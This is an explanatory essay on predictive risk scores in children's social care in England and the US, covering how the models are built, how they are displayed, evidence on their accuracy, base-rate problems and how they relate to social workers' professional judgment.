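# Algorithmic risk scores and social workers' professional judgment

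## Risk scores and the decisions they inform

Children's social care is a public service that supports families in difficulty and intervenes when a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. In England, local councils run it. Much of the work is judging, from incomplete information, what is likely to happen to a child. Since the mid-2010s, some agencies have given their staff a statistical estimate to consult when making these judgments. The estimate comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical model trained on past records to estimate how likely a stated outcome is for a child or family. Staff see the result either as a risk score, which is a number, often a rank from 1 to 20, or as a risk flag, which is a yes-or-no alert.

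Councils had practical reasons to try risk scores. The University of Bristol blog post *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* points to shrinking budgets and workforces, and to official reviews of the deaths of children whom services had failed to identify as at risk. A social worker or team still makes the decision, using professional judgment, which is a reasoned view of the case formed from contact with the family, records, training and discussion with colleagues. How a risk score affects that judgment depends a good deal on which decision the worker is making.

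### From referral to court in England

If a primary school teacher contacts the council about a boy of eight who has missed three weeks of term and has twice come to school with bruises, the contact is called a referral. A duty team at what councils call the front door, often working alongside police and health staff, checks what the agencies already hold on the family. The team then decides whether to close the matter, suggest early help, open an assessment or move at once to child protection. The nearest equivalent in American agencies is screening, the decision whether to investigate a report about a child or close it.

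Early help is support for a family before statutory intervention is needed, such as a parenting course or weekly visits from a family support worker. Parents can refuse it. If a child seems to need more, a social worker assesses whether they are "in need" under section 17 of the Children Act 1989, which broadly means that their health or development will suffer without the council's services.

The boundary between these two stages is changing. According to Stone King (2026), a law firm that advises schools, the new Family Help model combines targeted early help and child in need support, with one shared assessment, one team around the family and one plan. The national statutory guidance, *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), still places a lighter tier of community-based early help below it. Councils and their partners are introducing the change during 2026–27, guided by the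 government's *Families First Partnership programme guide*.

If the bruises give the council reasonable cause to suspect that the boy is suffering significant harm, or is likely to, it must carry out a child protection investigation under section 47 of the 1989 Act, known as a section 47 enquiry. Social workers see the boy, speak to his parents and gather what the school, the doctor and the police know. A conference of professionals and family members may then agree a child protection plan. If the plan fails, or the danger is acute, the council can begin care proceedings, in which a judge decides whether the legal threshold for a care order is met and whether the boy should live elsewhere.

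A score or flag could enter at several of these points. Before the teacher phoned, software searching the council's linked records might have flagged the family, and an early help worker might already have visited. At the front door, the duty worker could see a score beside the referral. This is the American arrangement, and *Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics* (Gillies, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) found that it is uncommon in England. During an assessment or a section 47 enquiry, an automatic alert could tell the boy's social worker that the police had logged a new incident at his address. No tool described below is used at the court stage. However, the best-known American models predict removal from home, the last step of the process, and workers see the score at the first step.

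### How a predictive risk model is built

Developers start building a risk score from past records. For the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using in August 2016, they used every referral the county collected between April 2010 and July 2014, with one record for each child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) lists the input variables, the facts used to make the prediction, which cover demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, receipt of public benefits, adult and juvenile criminal justice records, and behavioural health for everyone connected with the referral.

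The developers then choose a target outcome, the recorded event that the model will predict. Databases don't record harm itself, so Allegheny's developers used placement of the child outside the home and another hotline call about the same child as proxies. Both events depend on what adults and agencies did. In the model that predicts further calls, a child whom nobody reports again counts as a good outcome, regardless of what is happening at home.

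Training means finding the weight for each input that best reproduces the outcomes in the old records. In the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimated probability for a child with inputs x₁ to xₖ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where each b is a weight. With many inputs, a model can fit accidents in the old data that will not recur. The Decision Aide in Douglas County, Colorado, draws on 460 predictors, and its developers dealt with the problem by using a method called the lasso, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*. The lasso chooses the weights that minimise prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|b₁| + … + |bₖ|). A larger λ makes every weight more costly, and the weights of weak predictors shrink to exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the formula.

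A probability such as 0.083 is awkward to use on a busy hotline, so developers usually rank the predicted probabilities, divide them into twenty equal groups and number the groups from 1 to 20. A score of 20 places a child in the highest-risk twentieth of the records used to set the scale. It does not mean a 20 or 100 per cent chance of the predicted outcome. To produce a flag, someone must also set a cut-off above which the alert appears. The choice depends partly on staffing, because a lower cut-off gives workers more families to review, and partly on which mistakes the agency would rather make.

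Older tools can look similar on paper. For a consensus checklist, a panel of experts lists warning signs based on experience and research, without fitting the list to past outcomes, and the worker ticks those that apply. For a points-based actuarial tool, researchers use past outcomes to find a dozen or so items associated with later maltreatment and set the points for each, and the worker fills in the form and adds up the total. A predictive risk model extends the actuarial approach to hundreds of variables and replaces the form with software that takes the information from databases, so a worker can receive a score without having answered any questions about the family.

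Bristol City Council, in England, has used both a trained model and a sum of agreed risk factors to score children for exploitation. Its undated explanation for residents, *How your data is used in modelling*, describes both methods. For criminal exploitation, the council added up known risk factors in police data, such as drugs intelligence about a young person. It said it could not use prediction there because it had no clearly defined group of criminally exploited children on whom to train a model. For sexual exploitation, it did have a group of children whom key workers had identified as exploited, so it combined a count of police risk factors, such as going missing, with a model trained on those children.

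In their 2026 investigation, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess report that the criminal exploitation model also drew on rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. The two accounts differ somewhat and may describe different versions of the model. This is hard to check because Social Finance, a non-profit that reviewed the system in 2023, could not find the source code or the list of variables.

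### What appears on the worker's screen

The exploitation scores were built on a larger system, the Think Family Database, a fair example of the English approach. The database originated in the Troubled Families Programme, a national scheme under which councils identified households with several problems and claimed payment by results for helping them. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* says that the database covers about 55,000 families and combines records from social care, schools, housing, the police, the benefits department and the NHS. The indicators follow the national programme's concerns. Bristol Health Partners' *Think Family Database shows how joining up data can add value* mentions crime and antisocial behaviour, poor school attendance and children who need help.

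A Bristol social worker who looks up the boy in the example would open a report called the Children and Families View. It shows his immediate family, the services involved with them, and counts of recent events and "vulnerabilities". Most of these entries are recorded facts, such as a suspension. The council's first response advisors, who deal with new contacts, can see the same report, so linked data is available at this first stage in England even where predictions are not. The system also emails the lead professional when, for example, the police record a domestic incident in a family.

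One of the indicators is predictive and marks young people at risk of becoming NEET (not in education, employment or training). The council trained the model on teenagers who had been NEET for at least six months, starting at 16 or 17. Schools can see which of their pupils are at risk through a separate app that shows less detail than the social worker's view.

Bristol withdrew the exploitation models in May 2023 as "not fit for operational use", according to The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026). Wilding and Burgess report that the police had wanted one model for all five council areas in the force's territory but could not agree data sharing with the other councils, so they had rebuilt the scores on police data alone, without the social variables. Workers still saw a child exploitation score, although the data behind it had changed. Staff then noticed that children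 they expected to find on the list were missing, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries.

When a call comes in to Allegheny County, the software scores every child on the referral from 1 to 20, once for the risk of placement and once for the risk of another call, and shows the worker only the highest score. A family with three children produces six scores, so larger families have more chances of showing a high one, a consequence that De-Arteaga and colleagues do not dwell on when they describe this step. The call worker also has the caller's account and the county's records. The county intended the tool mainly for calls in which the information is vague or inconclusive, but it appeared on 92.5 per cent of referrals in the period the researchers studied. The highest placement scores also carry a label, and a worker needs a supervisor's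 approval to close those cases.

Douglas County's screen gives more context. A small group of staff there, called a RED team (for "read, evaluate and direct"), discusses each report and either closes it or assigns it for investigation. A dial on the left of the screen shows the child's score, from 1 to 20. A chart in the middle shows the predicted share of children at each score who will leave home within 24 months. Eiermann and colleagues report that, at the time of their study, this share was under 5 per cent for every score below 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20.

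With those percentages on the chart, a team can see that a 3 and an 8 mean nearly the same thing in practice, and that about two in three children with the top score will not be removed. An Allegheny call worker who sees only a score of 20 has to know already what it means in practice, or guess. Bristol's NEET flag gives the same mark to a young person just over the cut-off and one far beyond it. So when researchers report that workers followed or ignored a score, the way it was displayed may be part of the reason.

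### Finding families and screening calls

The American tools are used after someone has reported a concern about a child. The agency has to respond, its basic choice is whether to investigate, and the county's computers record both the score and the decision. This makes the tools easier to study, which helps explain why most field studies of deployed tools come from counties like these.

English councils have mostly used linked data at an earlier stage, to find families who might accept early help. The Local Government Association's *Predicting early interventions* describes one such project in North Somerset, where a team with a growing workload wanted to combine its separate systems so that frontline workers could work out what support each family would need. At this stage there may have been no allegation, and the worker has to decide whether to approach a family, what to offer, and how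 to explain the approach to parents who did not ask for it and can say no. Workers will already know some of the flagged families. Gary Davies, who led Bristol's data team, told Wilding and Burgess that most children with the highest exploitation scores already had a social worker or family worker.

This limits what English readers can take from American findings. Building a model involves the same steps in both countries, and interpreting a rank poses the same difficulties. Evidence on how hotline staff treat a score applies most directly to the English front door, but councils seldom use scores there, and English workers have more options than investigating or closing the case. The evidence applies to early help only by analogy. When a Pennsylvania call worker disregards a high score, the closed referral is recorded in the data, but an English family support worker who looks at a flag and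 decides not to ring may leave no record.

The English records are also weakest in early help, where councils have wanted to use them. According to the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), 79 per cent of councils collect a child's NHS number in all child protection and looked-after cases, but only 28 per cent do so in early help cases. Without a shared identifier, matching a child's school and medical records is partly guesswork, and a model trained on the matched records will reflect the errors.

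### How common predictive tools are in England

Nobody has an exact count of the councils using predictive models in children's services. The best recent evidence is the national survey published in July 2026 by the Local Government Association, the councils' membership body. It questioned heads of data and similar staff in November and December 2025, and 110 of 151 authorities replied. Seventy-nine per cent said that their children's services were using AI, which the questionnaire defined broadly enough to include systems that predict an outcome. However, the follow-up question about particular products listed only chatbots, office assistants, policy-search tools and note-takers. Among the 87 authorities using AI, 95 per cent had Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53 per cent had Magic Notes, a note-taking tool made for social care. Councils could report a predictive model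 only under "in-house product" (8 per cent) or "other" (18 per cent), which also covered any other unlisted tool they had bought or built.

Other answers give a rough indication of councils' use of predictive analytics. One of the 110 authorities named Xantura, a company that has sold predictive systems to several English councils, among its data systems. When councils rated their own maturity, 8 per cent chose a technology description that included "advanced analytics (predictive/AI)", and 10 per cent chose a service description in which predictive or prescriptive analytics support decisions.

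Neither figure is a usage rate, because each description bundled prediction with other achievements, such as secure cloud systems or seamless services. Respondents hesitating between two levels were instructed to choose the higher, which pushes the numbers up. But a council with one working model and otherwise ordinary systems would probably have placed itself a level lower and not been counted. A third of authorities had data staff who used statistical analysis such as regression in their daily work, which suggests that models built in-house are not widespread. A reasonable estimate is that a small minority of English children's services, perhaps around one in ten, use predictive tools, though the survey does not support a more precise figure.

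Even that figure could be too low. Only 63 per cent of London boroughs replied, and London is where Gillies and colleagues found much of the earlier activity. Ealing was buying a model from Hammersmith and Fulham. Hackney and Islington refused to release evaluations of their models, and Southwark had already dropped a Xantura system because of poor accuracy. Councils also report their use of data analytics inconsistently. When Gillies and colleagues sent their requests, 76 of 149 English councils said they used data analytics of any kind, although every council in the Troubled Families Programme had to link data to claim its payments. Thurrock denied using data for predictive analytics in children's services, while Xantura's website presented the council as a case study for a system that identified "relevant cohorts & risks". The University of Bristol post gives a higher figure, saying that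 one study identified 53 UK councils using predictive systems with children and families, but it does not name the study, so readers cannot check what counted as predictive.

The government's blog for its family programme, Supporting Families (2018), called the use of predictive analytics "immature" but described early evaluations as promising. Two years later, the foreword to Leslie, Holmes and colleagues' *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (2020) said that machine learning in the field was growing, in some places very rapidly. Growth since then has come mostly from language tools. Across all council services, the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found 83 per cent of responding councils using or exploring generative AI, which produces text or images, and 20 per cent using predictive AI.

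The AI tools that social workers now encounter most often are note-takers, which do a different job from risk models. A transcription tool records a home visit or meeting, turns the speech into text and drafts a case note for the worker to correct, but it makes no forecast about the child. It can still do harm, because an error in a case note may stay on a family's record for years. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils, and that their opinions of the tools' accuracy varied widely. These findings about transcription are not evidence about risk scores, and most of the 79 per cent of councils that use AI are not scoring families.

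In its March 2026 call for evidence, *AI & technology in children's social care*, the Department for Education said it had "limited information" on how councils use these technologies in practice. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced plans to use machine learning to identify at-risk children for early intervention, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. The article found the proposed methods strikingly similar to those already in use in Bristol.

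## Professional judgment and the case for statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas decades before any council linked its databases. Their results favoured the formulas, and the case for predictive risk models in child protection rests partly on this finding. Whether it applies to child protection depends on how social workers judge a case and what the models have to predict.

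### What counts as professional judgment

Professional judgment is a reasoned view of a case, so the worker can give reasons for it and a colleague can dispute them. A social worker who thinks an eight-year-old boy's bruises are accidental should be able to point to evidence, such as the doctor's opinion or what the boy told her when she saw him alone, and to say what would change her mind.

Intuition is quicker than professional judgment and harder to inspect, because it produces an answer without conscious steps, as when a worker leaves a tidy house feeling that something was wrong there. Munro (1999), in *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, follows the psychologist Kenneth Hammond in placing intuition and analysis at opposite ends of a continuum, and argues that workers should treat an intuition as a hypothesis to test. The worker's unease becomes part of her judgment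 once she has worked out what prompted it and looked for evidence either way. Official language sometimes blurs the distinction between intuition and judgment. In its *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers*, the UK government describes social care as "highly intuitive and context-specific" and then asks developers to give professional judgment a central place.

Discretion is a worker's freedom to make decisions within the limits set by the law and the employer. A worker can use discretion without much judgment, for instance by closing a referral because it is late on a Friday. Workers can also make a sound judgment but lack the power to act on it. In one case that Munro describes, social workers assessed a baby as being at high risk, but the court refused a care order and sent him home, where he was later killed.

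Following procedure means doing what the rules require, such as opening a section 47 enquiry when there is reasonable cause to suspect significant harm. The rules determine the next step, but a person still has to decide whether there is reasonable cause.

Leslie and colleagues list considered, impartial and evidence-based judgment among the profession's virtues. Working conditions make that standard hard to meet. *Professional judgment, practitioner expertise and organisational culture in child protection* (Whittaker, 2014) describes practitioners making decisions with limited knowledge and little time, while facing conflicting values and strong emotions.

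### How judgment goes wrong without an algorithm

Munro studied 45 British inquiry reports on child abuse, published between 1973 and 1994, and sorted the inquiries' criticisms by type of error. The most persistent criticism was that professionals were slow to revise their judgments. In fourteen cases, workers investigated an allegation, decided that it was unsubstantiated or that the risk was low, and then investigated later allegations poorly. Leanne White's social worker found no grounds for concern after a first allegation, then ignored referrals from two other sets of neighbours. The inquiries criticized workers in these cases for not reopening the first assessment, and seldom for the assessment itself.

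Workers also doubted new evidence only when it contradicted what they already thought. In ten cases, the reports discussed what children had told their social workers. Seven children denied abuse or agreed with their parents that an injury was an accident, and the workers believed all seven, although the inquiries later concluded that six had not told the truth. The other three children truthfully said that they were being abused, and the workers did not believe them.

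Social workers favoured what had come up in the latest interview over old or written information. Sixteen reports criticised workers for neglecting the family's history, and 25 for missing the significance of known risk factors. In eight cases social workers had not looked at their own files, and in one of these they missed that the child was on the child protection register.

Software could plausibly help with this last group of errors, because it retrieves a ten-year-old referral as easily as yesterday's. It could not prevent some of the other errors described in the reports. Heidi Koseda and Stephen Meurs both starved to death after social workers were reassured by the belief that a health visitor had seen them alive and well. The health visitor had called at the home but had seen only their siblings. A linked database would probably have shown a completed visit and given the same false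 reassurance. Munro found communication errors with serious consequences in 40 per cent of the inquiries.

These percentages do not measure how often social workers err. Inquiries follow disasters, so the sample leaves out families where workers held to a first impression and were right. Even within the sample, a quarter of the reports criticised nobody, and 42 per cent exonerated or praised the social workers. In *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work*, an earlier article on the same reports, Munro argues that a child's death does not prove anyone incompetent. However, Munro also cites some supporting evidence from ordinary practice. In Farmer and Owen's 1995 study of 120 case conferences, later reviews usually endorsed the first assessment even when it was deficient. The inquiries into Cleveland and Orkney, where agencies removed large numbers of children over suspected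 sexual abuse, also show that workers can be just as slow to give up a belief that a child is in danger.

Professionals also disagree about the same facts. Munro reports that Birchall and Hallett (1995) found wide differences, both between and within professions, in how people assessed written descriptions of child abuse cases. Yet researchers who observed real case conferences found a high level of consensus and little open conflict. The agreement at conferences may therefore partly reflect people's reluctance to dissent, and what happens to a family may depend on who takes the case. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began inside government, says that resources and the availability of information also influence these decisions.

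In *Knowledge Strategies for making Safeguarding decisions in Social Work*, Kleipoedszus (2024) asked 24 social workers to think aloud as they worked through written cases, including a baby with injuries and a teenager who self-harmed. Kleipoedszus then sorted what they said into parts of an argument, such as evidence, claims and rebuttals (reasons why a claim might not hold). Participants often raised their estimate of risk as they received more information, and they strongly tended to default to the child protection threshold. They seldom offered rebuttals, whatever their experience. Novices supported their claims more with general reasons, while experienced workers relied more on the evidence in the case.

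The participants treated many of their claims as provisional and could change them as new facts arrived, so they seem more flexible than the workers in Munro's inquiries. But they were reading an invented case for an hour, and had no relationship with the parents and no earlier decision to defend. They offered few rebuttals, which fits Munro's account better. Munro favours having workers argue against their own view, because psychologists found that this reduced overconfidence the most.

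### The argument from Meehl

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method, a professional weighs the facts in their head, while the statistical or actuarial method combines them using a rule derived from past cases. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems*, a Dutch study, makes the same distinction in child protection. "Clinical" here covers the judgment of any expert, including a social worker, and the statistical rule need not involve a computer.

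Meehl found about twenty comparisons, and in every one the statistical method did as well as the experts or better. In his preface to the 1996 edition, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 136 studies from many fields and said that no more than 5 per cent favoured clinicians. Many of the others were close to ties, so the careful claim is that rules predict at least as well as experts.

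Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set out the practical consequences in a 1989 article in *Science*, "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment". Their argument rests on the claims that a rule fitted to past outcomes predicts at least as accurately as an expert with the same information, and that more accurate predictions lead to better decisions. If both claims are true, an agency should follow the rule and allow its staff to depart from it only rarely.

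They argued that rules succeeded partly because a rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, whereas an expert's answer varies with tiredness, recent cases and the order in which the facts arrive. The weights in a rule are also based on what happened to earlier people, which experts often never find out. For example, a duty worker who closes a referral may hear of that child again only if somebody else reports a concern.

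Meehl did allow exceptions. In his example, which is still the standard one, a rule gives a man a high probability of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should disregard the rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this but warned that experts see such exceptions too often, because clinicians who were free to overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula alone. In child protection, an exception might be a violent partner released from prison yesterday or a grandmother who moved in this morning. Facts like these probably turn up more often on a home visit than in the psychological test results used in much of the early research, so the warning is probably weaker for child protection, though it still applies.

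### Whether rules predict better in child protection

Research on children gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Van der Put, Assink and Boekhout van Solinge (2017), in *Predicting child maltreatment*, pooled studies of risk assessment instruments and found that actuarial ones outperformed clinical ones. But a 2025 meta-analysis of 27 tools, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, found that tools for structured clinical judgment, in which a worker considers a fixed list of factors and then forms an overall view, did better than actuarial tools.

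In the 2025 analysis, the average area under the curve (AUC) across all the tools was 0.686. The AUC is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen child who has the outcome above a randomly chosen child who does not. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1, so 0.686 is modest. Both analyses compare kinds of instrument with each other, so they don't show how well a social worker would have done without one.

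A Dutch study, *Screening for potential child maltreatment in parents of a newborn baby* (2017), came closer to a direct comparison by testing a questionnaire, a nurse's judgment and the two combined. The combination had the highest AUC, at 0.720, but its margin of error ran from 0.593 to 0.847. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and the results are too imprecise to rule out most views in the debate.

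Meehl's comparison is also hard to apply to social work because he compared experts with rules that used the same facts, while a social worker and a predictive risk model usually have different ones. The model has the whole recorded history, including the parts that Munro's professionals forgot. The worker has seen the kitchen, heard how the mother speaks to her son and spoken to the school. The model might therefore predict less accurately than a worker who has visited the family, even if it would predict more accurately than one who had read only the database.

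What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, ran the best-known English test of statistical prediction in this field over 18 months with four councils, one each in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. In *Machine learning in children's services*, Clayton, Sanders and colleagues (2021) report that practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. One was whether a child whose case the council had closed with no further action would come back within 12 months and end up on a child protection plan or in care. Another was whether a family that had successfully finished early help would be referred to statutory services within a year. Each prediction started from a point when a social worker would be deciding whether, and how far, to intervene.

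The researchers built 24 models from three to seven years of council records. For some, they added information that software had extracted from the text of social workers' reports and assessments. Some models used only earlier cases to predict later ones, as a council would have to do in practice. The researchers then tested the models on cases that had not been used in training but whose outcomes were already known.

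The researchers decided in advance that a model would succeed if its average precision reached 0.65. Precision is the share of flagged children for whom the outcome occurs, and average precision summarises it over all possible cut-offs, from those that flag a few children to those that flag nearly all. A model that ranked children at random would score about the same as the proportion of children with the outcome, which was between 2 and 7 per cent for seven of the eight outcomes and at most 17 per cent for the eighth. None of the 24 models reached 0.65, and the researchers considered even that score too low for real use.

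On average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six out of ten flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Adding text from reports improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who led the organisation, had found that text helped a lot in an earlier project in a single borough. He suggested that changes in staff and working practices make the language of old reports a poor guide to new cases.

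Clayton and colleagues advised practitioners to consider whether such predictions are "really any better than guessing". On the published averages, they are. If 500 children in 10,000 cases have the outcome, a model with the average error rates would flag 250 children, of whom 100 would have the outcome. Drawing 250 names at random would find about 12. This comparison is rough because the averages combine eight different outcomes. The model's more serious failing is that it would miss the other 400 children, because a worker might take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

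The pilots also did not test Meehl's claim, because they compared the models with a fixed benchmark and did not ask social workers to predict the same outcomes for the same children. Workers might have missed more or fewer than four in five. The results do show that a council cannot assume it will get reliable flags by feeding its own records into standard methods. Clayton and colleagues thought that more cases might improve just over half of the models, but that data from further back in time probably would not.

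Social workers showed little support for predictive analytics. Of 129 whom the researchers polled, 34 per cent said that services should not use it at all. Only 26 per cent supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help.

Leicestershire County Council later supplied data for a test of that use. *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) used 14,360 records of children whom the council had assessed for early help between April 2019 and August 2022. The inputs were mostly about education, such as absence, exclusion and free school meals. The best model for predicting who would receive the most intensive support had an AUC of 0.63. It flagged 83 per cent of the children who received that support, and 38 per cent of its flags were correct.

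The model found 83 per cent of the children who received the support, but only by flagging most of the children in the dataset. In every 1,000 children, 331 received the support, and the model would flag roughly 720 to find 275 of them. About 38 per cent of its flags would be correct, compared with 33 per cent if all 1,000 children were flagged without a model. The researchers had lowered the cut-off to miss fewer children. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, half of the flags were correct, but the model found only 16 per cent of the children who received the support, so neither cut-off would save a triage team much work.

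Models elsewhere have scored higher. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* reports an AUC of 0.75 for 26,820 children receiving social care in Wales, using linked health, education and social care data. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC above 0.87 in Denmark, using 195,639 referrals and extensive information on each family. Better data may explain part of the gap. English councils could not simply copy the Danish model because they often lack a shared identifier for matching early help records. The models also predict different outcomes. The Danish model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child, a decision that officials make partly from the same recorded facts the model uses.

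### Rare outcomes and wrong flags

Even a fairly accurate tool produces many false positives when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 children will come to harm, and that a tool correctly flags 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 180 children who will come to harm and 485 who will not.

| | Come to harm | Do not come to harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
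| Flagged | 180 | 485 | 665 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,215 | 9,335 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 27 per cent of the flags are correct. The tool wrongly flags a small share of the unharmed children, but there are so many of them that they outnumber the harmed children on the list. In symbols, if b is the proportion of children who come to harm (the base rate), s the share of them the tool catches and f the share of the others it wrongly flags, then

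precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If 3 per cent of children in a group come to harm, and a tool flags 60 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the other children, 27 per cent of its flags will be correct (0.018 / 0.0665). If the same tool were used on a group in which 15 per cent of children come to harm, 68 per cent of its flags would be correct. The stage at which a tool is used therefore matters, because the base rate is much lower among all the families in a town than among children already reported to children's services.

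Munro cites an older estimate by Browne that screening 10,000 children in the general population using known risk factors would identify 33 high-risk cases, miss seven and wrongly flag 1,195 families. Fewer than 3 in 100 flags would therefore be correct. She adds that the odds improve among families already known to protective services, but that high accuracy is still difficult.

A tool can be informative even when some of its flags are wrong. In the invented group, a flagged child is about 21 times as likely to come to harm as an unflagged one. That is a good reason to look at the flagged families first, but not to assume the worst about any one of them, particularly as being wrongly flagged can itself harm a family. The tool also misses 120 children who come to harm, and a worker who trusted it might look at them last.

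Overall accuracy hides all of this. The invented tool is correct for 94 per cent of the children, and a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for about 97 per cent. Community Care quoted a Somerset council report which said that an algorithm for spotting recurring cases had "a success rate of 95%". If that meant overall accuracy, a council could have come close to it or beaten it for most of the outcomes in the What Works pilots by predicting that the outcome would never happen. Clayton and colleagues discounted AUC for a similar reason. Ten of their 24 models had an AUC above 0.65, but largely because they were good at recognising the many children who were not at risk.

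In Douglas County, 65 of every 100 children with the tool's top score of 20 would not be placed outside the home within 24 months, according to figures from Eiermann and colleagues. If the county flagged every child who scored 20, the flag's precision would be 35 per cent, slightly below the 40 per cent average of the English models that What Works judged unfit for use. The outcomes and populations differ, so these figures cannot rank the tools, but they do suggest that the Americans adopted theirs because they needed less from them. A hotline can use a score to help order its queue even if the score is wrong about most of the children at the top, provided that staff know it is.

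The score is designed to predict placement, which matches harm only loosely, so the 65 children who stayed at home can't be counted as 65 mistakes. Some may have stayed because the county stepped in and the help worked. Others may have suffered harm that nobody discovered. Some of the 35 removals may also have been unnecessary.

### What the target outcome leaves out

Developers know this but have a reason to choose placement anyway. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, acknowledges that agencies have some discretion over foster care but calls it one of the firmer signs of severe concern in their records. Removing a child usually requires more evidence than opening an investigation, and is done less casually than calling a hotline. Placement is therefore a defensible choice among the outcomes available in a database.

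It is still an agency's decision, and a model that predicts it well has learned how the agency behaves. If a county's workers used to remove children from chaotic flats sooner than from chaotic houses, a model trained on their decisions would give children in the flats higher scores, and those scores would look accurate when tested against further decisions by the same workers. The Danish AUC of 0.87 and the Leicestershire study raise the same doubt. The Leicestershire researchers describe children as having "required" early help, but the records show only what the council's triage team decided. If the team wrongly turned a child away and the model would have done the same, the prediction counts as correct.

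Meehl's comparison of experts with statistical rules needs an outcome that is independent of the experts. A patient's later death or a student's grades can show that an expert's prediction was wrong. When the outcome is the expert's own decision, a rule can imitate the expert more consistently but cannot be more accurate. Consistency has some value because professionals disagree so much, but it is less valuable than accuracy.

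Researchers can check scores against events the agency does not control, such as injuries that bring a child to hospital, instead of against the agency's own decisions. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that did this and notes a complication. Agencies tend to intervene in families they consider high-risk, and if the intervention prevents an injury, a correct warning looks like a false positive. Hospital records are still better evidence than a second set of agency decisions, because they include harm in families where the agency took no action.

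Harm that nobody reports does not enter the records. The Dutch study of family support cites estimates of 34 maltreated children per 1,000 a year from official reports and 99 per 1,000 from people's own accounts. The ratio may be different in England, but no country's records are likely to be complete, and a model trained on them counts the unreported children as safe. Munro's inquiries suggest which children these might be. In ten of the fourteen cases where workers saw little risk, some of the allegations came from members of the public, whose reports carried far less weight than those of professionals. A database would have shown no harm confirmed after those allegations until the final tragedy.

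### Scores compared with case notes

People recorded most of a model's input data for other purposes. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which American caseworkers rate a family's risk factors from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). WARM is not itself a predictive risk model, but developers have reused its variables in later algorithms. The researchers compared caseworkers' written notes with their ratings for the same families, using an existing dataset of 2,000 cases from Washington State in which an earlier team had converted the notes into numerical codes.

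They counted cases where the notes described a risk but the form recorded none, and cases where the notes indicated no risk but the form recorded a moderate or high one.

| Risk factor | Risk in the notes, none on the form | No risk in the notes, moderate or high on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's negative emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
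| Caregiver does not recognise the problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column gives percentages of the cases in which the notes described the risk, and the second gives percentages of the cases in which they did not. When a caseworker's notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk nearly a third of the time. Someone building a model from the forms alone would have a different picture of these families than someone who read the notes would.

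Saxena and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure WARM's accuracy, because the same caseworker filled in the form and wrote the notes. Some mismatches are not errors. A worker might record sexual abuse on the form, then explain in the notes that the mother had acted to protect the child and that no danger remained. Other risks may have emerged after the worker completed the form. The comparison does show that a rating omits the reasons behind it, and that this loss is large for some factors and slight for others.

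The researchers also modeled which WARM ratings best predicted a caseworker's overall view of the risk to a child. The parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest effect, with each extra point of concern multiplying the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.5. The cooperation rating is the caseworker's impression, and how well a parent cooperates depends partly on how the caseworker treats them. A mother who stops answering the door after a brusque first visit gets a worse rating, which is then treated as a fact about her. Cooperation ratings also correlated closely with ratings for parenting skills and nurturance, so a bad relationship with a caseworker could worsen several ratings at once.

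Models like Allegheny's, which draw on benefit, court and health records, avoid much of this problem because their data don't include details such as whether the mother opened the door. For English councils, the comparison is mainly a caution about models that use social workers' own assessments. The What Works researchers found that having the models analyse the text as well was no easy remedy.

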